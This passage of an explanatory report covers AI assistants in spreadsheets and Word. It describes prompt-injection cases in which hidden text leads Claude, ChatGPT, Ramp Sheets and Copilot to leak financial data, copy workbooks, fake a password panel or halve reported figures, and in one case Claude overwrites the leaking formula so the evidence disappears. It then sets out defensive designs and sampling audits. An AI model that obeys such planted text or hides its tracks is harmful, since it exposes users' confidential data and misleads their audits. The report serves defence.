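| July 2026 | Copilot in Word | Alters figures and spreads to the next file | User must give Copilot the file as a source | Two partial fixes |

PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes an attack on Claude for Excel that the company documented on 18 November 2025, during a private test of the product. The workbook held a confidential financial model and a table of industry growth rates that the user had pasted in from an outside source. The table contained instructions in text the same colour as its background. When the user asked for a chart comparing the model with the growth rates, Claude asked for permission to "Add visualization" but did not show what it would put in the cell.

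After the user agreed, Claude inserted a formula that loads a picture from the attacker's server. Claude had added revenue growth, margins and other figures to the end of the picture's web address, so Excel sent them to the attacker when it requested the picture. Excel's own warnings about outside connections did not appear, because the user had created the workbook on the same computer. A clerk who pastes supplier data into a new workbook would not see those warnings either.

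Anthropic had already told users of the October 2025 preview to avoid spreadsheets from untrusted sources. After PromptArmor's finding, it added a warning for content that contacts outside servers. PromptArmor retested the product on 24 November and found that the warning did not always appear and did not show invisible characters, which could hide data in an address. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted the attack much better, but the attack worked on Sonnet 4.5, which users could still select.

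Ramp Sheets, a spreadsheet with a built-in assistant, had almost the same flaw but didn't ask for approval. According to *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, PromptArmor reported the flaw to Ramp on 19 February 2026. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, explaining that the report had arrived while it was changing its disclosure programme, and said on 16 March that it had resolved the issue. PromptArmor's account doesn't describe the fix, so a customer can't tell from it whether Ramp added an approval step or blocked such formulas.

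Microsoft (2026) classified the March flaw in Excel as cross-site scripting, an old type of vulnerability in which software puts outsiders' input into a web page without making it harmless. It warned that an attacker could use the flaw to make Copilot's Agent mode send data out without any action by the user. The advisory doesn't mention instructions to the model, so the flaw may not have involved prompt injection. An ordinary software bug can apparently leak data through an assistant with network access, however well the model resists hostile text.

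Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The GCVE (2026) record also lists a score of 4.7 from the US standards institute NIST, which judged that the attack does require some user action. The record includes no explanation for the disagreement.

The most extensive attack was on ChatGPT for Google Sheets. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes how hidden text in an imported sheet led ChatGPT to run an external script with permissions the user had given the extension. The script copied the open workbook, followed a link in it to another, and continued until it had copied 12 workbooks. It could also cover the ChatGPT panel with a fake one that requested passwords. The attack worked even when the user had turned off automatic edits, and pressing "stop" did not end a running script.

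PromptArmor reported this to OpenAI on 8 May 2026 and followed up twice. It had received only an automated reply when it published its findings on 27 May, so only PromptArmor's account is available.

The July case concerned Word, not Excel. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document in small white text. Word removes colour and font size before passing text to the model, so Copilot could read what the user could not see. Copilot halved the numbers in a financial report and copied the hidden instructions into the finished file. Måløy explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that this file can then affect other documents even if the original is no longer present.

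Microsoft released two mitigations, including a model upgrade, but Måløy could still reproduce the attack, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* says the mitigations made his original versions harder to use. It adds that he did not show that opening or sharing a file was enough to trigger the attack. Microsoft advises customers to be careful with content from unknown sources and to review what Copilot writes. Måløy's result does not establish that the same attack works in Excel. If the attack did work there, a supplier's text could spread from the department's workbook into one that another office builds from it.

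### Evidence of real attacks

None of these accounts describes an attack on a real organisation. Microsoft said in its March advisory that nobody had exploited the Excel flaw and that exploitation was unlikely, and Cisco Talos (2026) repeated this assessment. The US agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 11 March. Gridinsoft found no public evidence of real attacks using the Word technique, and PromptArmor's three cases are its own demonstrations.

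This is less reassuring than it would be for an attack that leaves obvious damage. In some of PromptArmor's tests, Claude checked the cell before the picture had loaded, treated the result as an error and replaced the formula with a normal chart. By then the data had already leaked, and replacing the formula removed the evidence from the workbook.

Records of the assistant's activity can also be incomplete. Pluto Security, another security company, reported in 2026 that neither Microsoft's audit tools nor Anthropic's recorded what the Claude add-ins sent. Anthropic has since made Excel sessions available to large customers through its Compliance API, a service for retrieving activity records, but still leaves them out of its ordinary audit logs. A customer without that service might have little to examine after a suspected leak.

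### Anthropic's guidance on untrusted workbooks

As of early December 2026, Anthropic still advised using Claude for Excel only with trusted spreadsheets. It acknowledges that its tests found cases where hidden instructions could make Claude extract sensitive information, change critical data or take destructive actions if users let it act without checking.

According to Anthropic's current page, Claude asks for confirmation before any "risky operation", but the page no longer lists which operations this covers. In June, Anthropic listed formula functions that fetch or import web data, refer to cells indirectly, run commands or code, open files, load images or read system information. Claude may still ask about all of these, but customers can't confirm that from the page. A department that relies on these confirmation requests should test them with harmless examples in its own version of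 Excel.

Anthropic also recommends making a trusted copy of the workbook before asking for extensive edits, and Claude warns users before overwriting existing data. A copy protects the original from unwanted changes but doesn't prevent a leak, because a copied supplier table contains the same confidential data and text written by suppliers.

### One record per request

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that a model may obey hostile text and ask how to limit the damage. They argue that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose assistants can meet this standard with current models, so they propose narrower systems. In their case studies, they analyse which attacks each design permits but do not measure attack success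 rates.

The map-reduce pattern suits bulk labelling well. In the "map" step, a separate model request handles each document and returns a restricted answer. In the "reduce" step, an ordinary program can combine the answers with a calculation that no single false answer can distort much. A second model can combine them instead, but only if software first checks that the answers cannot contain instructions, for example by accepting only numbers.

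For the supplier table, the map step makes 10,000 requests, each with one record, and the reduce step is a program that counts the labels. A malicious description can then change only its own record's label, so a supplier that uses one to avoid a high-risk label lowers the count of high-risk suppliers by one.

Adding up extracted figures is less safe than counting labels because one wrong figure can greatly distort the total. Suppose each of the 10,000 suppliers has a turnover of £2 million, for a true total of £20 billion. If one record makes the model return £50 billion, the total rises to about £70 billion, even though that answer is a number and every other answer is right. The median would still be £2 million. Rejecting implausible values would catch this error, but not a modest exaggeration.

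The main drawback is that giving up batch prompts could make labelling over five times as expensive, going by the savings Pipal and colleagues measured, although the half-price batch services would offset some of the increase. The department would also lose any accuracy gained from batching.

### No tools for the model that reads records

A labelling model does not need to be able to search the web, send e-mail or edit a workbook. If the program sends it one record and accepts only text in return, an injected instruction to e-mail the supplier list has no effect, even if the model tries to follow it.

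For more complicated tasks, which need tools, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "dual LLM" pattern, proposed by Willison, that divides the work between two models. One model plans the task and can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which the other model processes without access to tools. The planning model can refer to the second model's answer by a placeholder, such as "the supplier's e-mail address", and ordinary software fills in the real value when it carries out the action.

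This prevents hostile text from adding actions, but the text can still change the values that planned actions use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the model that reads the text copies private notes into a reply, and the system then sends the reply as planned. The department could create the same problem by giving the model each supplier's description together with confidential staff comments, then e-mailing the model's explanation to the supplier. The safest protection is to leave the comments out of the request.

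The main drawback is reduced flexibility, because the department has to decide the steps before the model reads anything. That is easy when every record needs the same label. It is harder when the next step depends on what a description contains, which is the kind of work people want an assistant for.

### A fixed list of permitted labels

A program can keep formulas and web addresses out of the label column by accepting only labels from a fixed list. Asking the model in the prompt to use only two labels doesn't guarantee this, because the model might ignore the request.

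The list of permitted labels does not stop a supplier from falsifying its own label, because the label it wants is on the list. The following table assumes one record per request, a model without tools and a program that accepts only the two permitted labels.

| Aim of the hostile text | Result |
|---|---|
| Flag a competitor | Fails, because the competitor's record is in another request |
| Put a formula in the label column | Fails, because the program rejects it |
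| Send the supplier list to an outside server | Fails, because the model has neither the list nor a connection |
| Clear a high-risk supplier that wrote the text | Can succeed, because "not high-risk" is a valid label |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same gap in a system that ranks job applicants. Their design prevents one CV from discrediting others, but a CV can still raise its own score. They think this adds little danger, because an applicant could get the same result with a particularly good-looking CV.

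That argument is less convincing when the attacker wrote only part of the record. If the supplier's record also includes a poor credit rating from an outside agency, the model would weigh flattering text against that rating, but a successful instruction could make the model ignore it. The department could reduce this risk by applying a fixed rule to the rating before the model sees the record, so that no label can clear a supplier rated below a certain level.

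With a fixed list of two labels, the department also gets no written reason for the model's choice, and a record that fits neither category is still put in one. A third label, "needs review", solves the second problem but gives staff more work. It also means a hostile supplier gains less by confusing the model, because unclear records go to a person.

### Output stored as text

When a task needs free text, storing the model's answer as text prevents formula injection. The equivalent restriction for an assistant is to let it write plain values but not formulas.

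This measure would have blocked the formulas that leaked data in Claude for Excel and Ramp Sheets, but not the script in ChatGPT for Google Sheets, which didn't depend on a formula. It also wouldn't stop a second model from following instructions stored as text. In the Word case, the copied instructions were only text, and they were still a danger to the next document.

A labelling script loses little if it may write only values, because numbers can go into a separate column after a check. The restriction is a bigger problem for an assistant, because users often want it to build a forecast or repair a broken calculation, and it can't do either with values alone.

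### No outside connections

Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers limits the damage if an assistant obeys hostile text. PromptArmor recommends that administrators restrict the kinds of Excel content that make network requests and that organisations require users to turn off the assistant's web search. It also advises against putting internet content and confidential data in the same workbook.

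These restrictions have to cover every route by which data can leave the workbook. Blocking picture formulas alone would not have stopped the script in Google Sheets, and an assistant may also have connectors to e-mail or chat services. Even a complete block does not protect the data inside the workbook from changes, since an assistant can replace a supplier's bank details without an external connection.

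Instructing a model not to connect to outside services does not technically block it from doing so. Pluto Security found that the system prompt for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint stated that Claude could not send messages or connect to outside services, while the same request gave it access to the user's e-mail, calendar and Slack connectors. Claude used them after one follow-up question from the user. Anthropic replied that the statement was product guidance, not a security control. Pluto's test used a question from the user rather than hostile text in a cell, so it does not show that a supplier could trigger the connectors through a spreadsheet.

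Blocking external connections also stops legitimate ones. A workbook that needs exchange rates could take them from a file that staff import each morning, or administrators could allow one approved source. Each exception needs care, because attackers could use an approved service that stores or forwards data to get information out of the workbook.

### Approval that shows the full formula

An approval request is useful only if it shows what will happen. In PromptArmor's test, the request "Add visualization" gave the user no way to notice the attacker's address. According to PromptArmor's later article on Ramp, Anthropic's improved warning displays the full formula, so a careful user has a chance to refuse it.

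PromptArmor reports that GPT for Excel and Sheets asks for approval only once per session, and that this approval covers later edits. A user who approves a harmless change could therefore unknowingly authorise a hostile one later in the session. PromptArmor also suspects that a language model decides when Claude's expanded warning appears, which might explain why the warning sometimes failed to appear. A fixed rule that checks every formula for functions with network access would be more predictable and could also reveal invisible characters.

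Approving 10,000 cells one at a time, at five seconds each, would take about 14 hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. The software could group identical formulas into one request and show exceptions separately, which would make an unusual formula easier to spot.

Full display also helps less when the harmful change is not a formula. A new bank account number looks like any other number, so a user can judge it only by checking it against a trusted source.

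### Using an assistant after the labels are in place

The department can use an assistant for charts and calculations if the workbook contains no text from suppliers. A script without tools could label the original table, and a program could then copy only the supplier numbers, permitted labels and checked figures into a new file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise recommend combining design patterns, because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

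The new file would not include the supplier descriptions, so the assistant could count high-risk suppliers by country but could not explain why a particular supplier was high-risk. Staff would have to look up the descriptions in the original table. They would have no reason to do this for a supplier whose hostile description had caused it to be labeled "not high-risk".

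## How to audit thousands of model-labelled records

An audit of the supplier table has to establish how many of the 10,000 labels are wrong, whether the error rate differs between flagged and cleared suppliers, whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and whether anyone has tampered with the data. A random sample is enough to estimate the overall error rate, but comparing groups requires extra records from each group, and finding tampering requires checking every row.

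The department should finish its prompt before the audit starts, because a prompt will score better on the records staff used to improve it than on new ones. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of the human-labelled records to write prompts, 40–60% to choose between finished prompts, and 20–30% for a final test. The final test needs its own records because the chosen prompt may have scored highest partly by luck. They also advise setting the required level of agreement in advance, so that nobody lowers the standard after seeing the result.

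### Estimating the error rate from a sample

In a simple random sample, every record has the same chance of selection. Suppose staff label 300 randomly chosen suppliers from a table of 10,000 and find that the model mislabelled 16, or 5.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8.5%, so the table probably contains between 300 and 850 wrong labels. A sample of 300 would give nearly the same interval for a table of 100,000 records, because precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the table size. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many records.

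If staff find no errors in a random sample of *n* records, the rule of three lets them be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 3 divided by *n*. The usual formula would wrongly give a margin of error of zero. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones are all right is 0.99^300, or just under 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the limit for 300 records is about 1%.

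| Records checked, with no errors found | Error rate could still be | Wrong labels in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A single error in a sample of 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The same arithmetic shows how common a type of mistake must be for a sample to be likely to include it. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a set of guidelines for lawyers who search large document collections, recommends samples of 400, 1,200 or 6,000 documents for different purposes. A sample of 400 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given type that makes up 0.75% of the collection. A sample of 6,000 has the same chance of including a type that makes up 0.05%.

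Stratified sampling divides the table into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. The purchasing department has good reason to use it, because a simple random sample of 300 suppliers would contain only about 25 flagged ones, too few to estimate precision well or to compare foreign suppliers with domestic ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) think a simple random sample is enough for most legal document reviews, because stratification complicates the analysis.

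### Why cleared records need their own sample

The 40 high-risk suppliers that the model missed are among the 9,160 it cleared, so staff can find them only by checking cleared suppliers. Even if staff check 300, there is a little over one chance in four that they find none of the 40. After such a result, by the rule of three, up to 1% of the cleared suppliers, or about 92, could still be high-risk. If 92 were, the model would have caught only 360 of 452 high-risk suppliers, or 80%.

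Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to find the documents they must hand over to the other side. To check for relevant documents that the software missed, they use an elusion test, which a US federal court described in 2018 in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*. Reviewers draw a random sample of the documents the software set aside as irrelevant and count how many are relevant. The share that are relevant is called elusion. Relativity's guide to its document review software, *Review validation statistics*, describes it as the "error rate of the discard pile".

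A low elusion rate can be misleading. In the supplier table, the model missed 10% of the high-risk suppliers, but its elusion rate is only 0.44% (40 of the 9,160 unflagged suppliers). A model that flagged nobody would miss all 400 high-risk suppliers and still have an elusion rate of only 4%. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work at Relativity, warn against treating elusion as the opposite of sensitivity (lawyers call it recall).

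In one example, a collection holds 500,000 documents, of which an earlier sample suggested that 10,000 were relevant. Reviewers check 1,500 of the documents that the software set aside as irrelevant and find ten relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. This implies that the software missed about 3,300 relevant documents and found only 67% of the total, with a confidence interval from 41% to 83%. Even this wide interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the estimate of 10,000 as exact.

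*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, also warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* describes a similar check, required by a 2018 order in an antitrust case. The sample combined 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that nobody had read because the software had ranked them too low. An expert then reviewed all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

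Hiding the original labels matters because a reviewer who knows the model cleared a supplier may look less hard for problems. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend showing reviewers, after this blind review, the cases where they disagreed with the original label and letting them change their minds. This corrects slips, but it could also lead reviewers to defer to the model. Ahmadia's team therefore also recommends logging every change, which would show whether most changes were towards the model's label.

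### Why a sample is weak against attack

If one record in 10,000 contains hostile text, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Staff would need to read 9,500 records to have a 95% chance. With 20 hostile records, as in the earlier example, a sample of 300 has about a 46% chance of including at least one. Reviewers could still overlook the hostile text if their screen hides white text or invisible characters, so they should see the same plain text that the model received.

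Sampling works for accidental errors because a kind of mistake that affects few records usually does little harm to the total. But in an attack, one altered bank account can cost more than all 520 accidental mistakes, and a larger sample is an inefficient way to look for it.

### Checks that cover every record

A program can check all 10,000 rows for missing, duplicated or implausible entries at almost no cost. The simplest check is to confirm that the finished table has as many rows as the original, that every identifier appears exactly once, and that every label is on the permitted list. The program can also compare the columns that the model should not have touched with a read-only copy of the original table, which would reveal a changed bank account. Neither check can establish whether the labels are right.

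Counting how often each value appears can expose errors that look reasonable one at a time, such as the $34 million that a model assigned to each of about 1,100 government contracts. Checking the format of the values can expose other errors. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, describe a program that the British tax authorities used to audit businesses' spreadsheets. It searched for numbers stored as text, which Excel counts as zero when it adds up a column. Some businesses had used this to reduce their tax. The same search would find losses in the supplier table that became text when someone added a protective apostrophe.

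Comparison with official data is more powerful, provided the data is independent. Panko and Ordway describe the case of John Rusnak, a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst who hid losses of $691 million. The bank calculated a risk figure for each trader from data that support staff were supposed to collect themselves. Rusnak persuaded them to use figures from his own computer, and he had manipulated those figures. A department that checked a supplier's turnover against the supplier's own website would make a similar mistake. A company register or a credit agency would be a better source, although both may be out of date.

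Test records with known answers show whether the system still works after a change. Panko and Ordway point out that people tend to choose test cases they expect to succeed, when they should choose cases likely to cause a failure. For the department, these might include a record in which the supplier mentions a loan default in the last sentence, or one in which it describes its business in German. Test records cover only the problems someone thought of, so staff can't use them to estimate the table's error rate. Staff also have to remove the test records before counting the labels.

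A log lets auditors trace a problem to its source. Fang and colleagues recommend recording the full prompt, the model's name and version, the settings, the time and the output for every request. If the provider replaced the model halfway through the job, the log may show which version labelled which suppliers. Ahmadia and colleagues say a new audit may be necessary whenever the prompt, the model or the mix of records changes substantially. The log needs protection because it contains a copy of everything suppliers submitted.

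### How many errors people find

An audit treats reviewers' labels as correct, but people overlook many errors even when they are looking for them. In three experiments summarised by Panko and Ordway, individuals inspecting spreadsheets found 51%, 66% and 63% of the planted errors. In the third, groups of three found 83%, and most of the improvement was in errors that individuals were least likely to notice.

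Reviewers who read too quickly can also miss errors. In a study of computer programs that Panko and Ordway cite, inspectors reading 50 lines an hour found faults in 1.6% of lines, while those reading 200 lines an hour found them in 0.6%. A reviewer who hurries through the supplier records could similarly report a misleadingly low error rate.

*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) provides evidence from working spreadsheets, which auditors checked using an 11-step protocol. They first ran two commercial auditing programs, one of which mapped which cells in each sheet held text, numbers, original formulas and copied formulas. They looked in these maps for cells that broke a pattern, then investigated the cells the programs had flagged, and finally read every formula they had not yet checked.

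The auditors found 483 errors in 50 spreadsheets. They found 44% of them with the maps, 37% with automated tests, and 18% by reading the remaining formulas. They read the formulas last, when there were fewer errors left to find, and nobody knows how many errors all three methods missed. The automated tests were unreliable on their own. In the program that drew the maps, 90% of the test warnings were false alarms, and the tests missed 64% of the cells that the auditors eventually classified as wrong.

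Powell and colleagues nevertheless consider auditing software far more effective than unaided reading. Panko and Ordway doubt that it can replace reading every cell, since a program is unlikely to detect that a formula applies the wrong idea or that someone forgot to include the rent. In *How to review a spreadsheet*, ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, advises reviewers to concentrate on the most critical parts of a large workbook, arguing that checking every cell would take so long that they would cut corners.

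Auditing software can find few signs of error in a column of labels, so someone has to read the descriptions. Experience with legal documents suggests that people do this kind of reading no more reliably than they inspect formulas. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. In a more recent study, people found about 55% of the relevant documents and a generative AI system found 96%. The authors have ties to Relativity, which gives them an interest in such comparisons, but the 2011 study predates generative AI and also found that people miss relevant documents.

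Reviewers' mistakes can distort an audit of the cleared suppliers because real misses are so rare. A random sample of 1,500 cleared suppliers would contain about seven high-risk ones. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of the ordinary suppliers as high-risk, they would add about 15 false misses and triple the apparent elusion rate. If they overlooked a third of the real misses, the count would fall from seven to about five. Having a second person check only the apparent misses would remove the false ones but not recover the real ones the first reviewer overlooked, so two people should read every record in the sample independently.

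### A second model as checker

A second model can read the records of all 9,160 cleared suppliers, which staff cannot. It helps less the more often it repeats the first model's mistakes. The table assumes both models are equally accurate. The middle row uses 0.56, the average correlation Hossain and colleagues found among leading models on a different task.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Misses found | False alarms | Misses remaining |
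|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 456 | 4 |
| 0.56 | 16 | 201 | 24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If the correlation were 0.56, staff who checked the 217 suppliers on which the models disagreed would find 16 misses, while they would expect to find only one by checking 217 cleared suppliers at random. A second model therefore helps staff find errors, but it is a poor way to count them. The department would not know about the other 24 suppliers that both models wrongly cleared, and the second model's output would look the same if there were 240 of them.

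Checkers also vary greatly in quality. Zhang and Martinez tested seven open models and, for each, added the share of wrong answers it accepted to the share of right answers it rejected. On the balanced part of the test, this total was 9% for the best model, Gemma 4 26B, and 91% for the smallest, which accepted 79% of the wrong answers. A department would have needed human labels to tell the two apart. The task was also easier than checking suppliers, because the models were given the right answer.

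Hostile text that fools one model may also fool a second model used to check its labels. Running the same model again is even less useful, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. The model's written reasons can't replace an audit either. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that these reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may make reviewers trust it too much.

The two methods work well together if the department records their results separately. It can correct the errors the second model helps find, then draw a random sample from the corrected table. It can also sample more heavily from the suppliers on which the models disagree, as long as those on which they agree still have a known chance of selection.

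### A worked plan for the 10,000 suppliers

This plan uses the earlier version of the table in which half the suppliers are foreign and the model wrongly flags more of them. The sample sizes would need to change for a different table.

1. **Set the limit.** Before anyone sees a result, the department writes down its definition of "high-risk" and decides how many misses it can accept. Here the limit is 1% of the cleared suppliers, or about 92.
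2. **Check every row.** Staff compare identifiers, values and untouched columns with the original table and with official data. They read the description of every cleared supplier that has a poor outside credit rating. They correct any errors they find, but leave these records out of the error estimate unless they also come up in the random sample.
3. **Draw the first sample.** It contains 150 flagged domestic suppliers, 150 flagged foreign ones, and 375 cleared suppliers from each group. Staff mix all 1,050 into one list and hide the model's labels. Two people label each supplier separately, and a third settles disagreements.
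4. **Apply the stopping rule.** If the 750 cleared suppliers include no more than two misses, the audit stops and the cleared list passes. If they include eight or more, it fails. With three to seven, staff label another 375 cleared suppliers from each group. The list passes if the total for all 1,500 is seven or fewer, and otherwise fails.

The limits of two and seven are strict because the list has two chances to pass. If 1% or more of the cleared suppliers were high-risk, the list would pass less than 5% of the time. The example model's list, with 40 misses, would pass after the first 750 about 35% of the time and overall about 70% of the time, so the department would reject an acceptable list in about three audits out of ten. A larger sample would make this less likely, but adding a few more records after each disappointing result would eventually let a bad list pass by luck.

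At two minutes per supplier for each of two readers, the first stage takes 70 hours and both stages take 120. A typical result after both stages would look like this:

| Group | Suppliers | Sample | Wrong labels in sample | Estimated wrong labels in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, domestic | 324 | 150 | 67 | 145 |
| Flagged, foreign | 516 | 150 | 98 | 337 |
| Cleared, domestic | 4,676 | 750 | 3 | 19 |
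| Cleared, foreign | 4,484 | 750 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,800 | 172 | 525 |

The last column multiplies each group's error rate by its number of suppliers. The weighted estimate of the overall error rate is about 5.2%, with a margin of about half a percentage point. A simple random sample of 1,800 would have a margin of about 0.9 points. Dividing the 172 errors by the sample size of 1,800 would give 9.6%, which is too high because the sample deliberately over-represents flagged suppliers. The department can also use the stratified sample to correct its totals, as long as it keeps the weights.

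The cleared list just passes, with seven misses. Its estimated sensitivity is 89%, but with so few misses the true figure could be roughly 80% to 95%. The flags are much less reliable. About 45% of the flags on domestic suppliers and 65% on foreign ones are wrong, a difference too large to be due to chance. The department should not hold back any payment until someone has read the supplier's record, so the records of the 540 flagged suppliers outside the sample need reading too.

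If the cleared list fails, staff should look for a common cause among the misses, revise the definition or the prompt, and label the whole table again. A few errors can reveal the cause. In Fang and colleagues' study of student goals, the model gave seven wrong scores in a set of ten conversations, and each was one point too high. Its written reason for one of them showed that it was giving credit for measurable goals, when the task was to score only how specific the goals were. Staff can use the suppliers from a failed audit to improve the prompt, but they need a fresh sample for the next audit.
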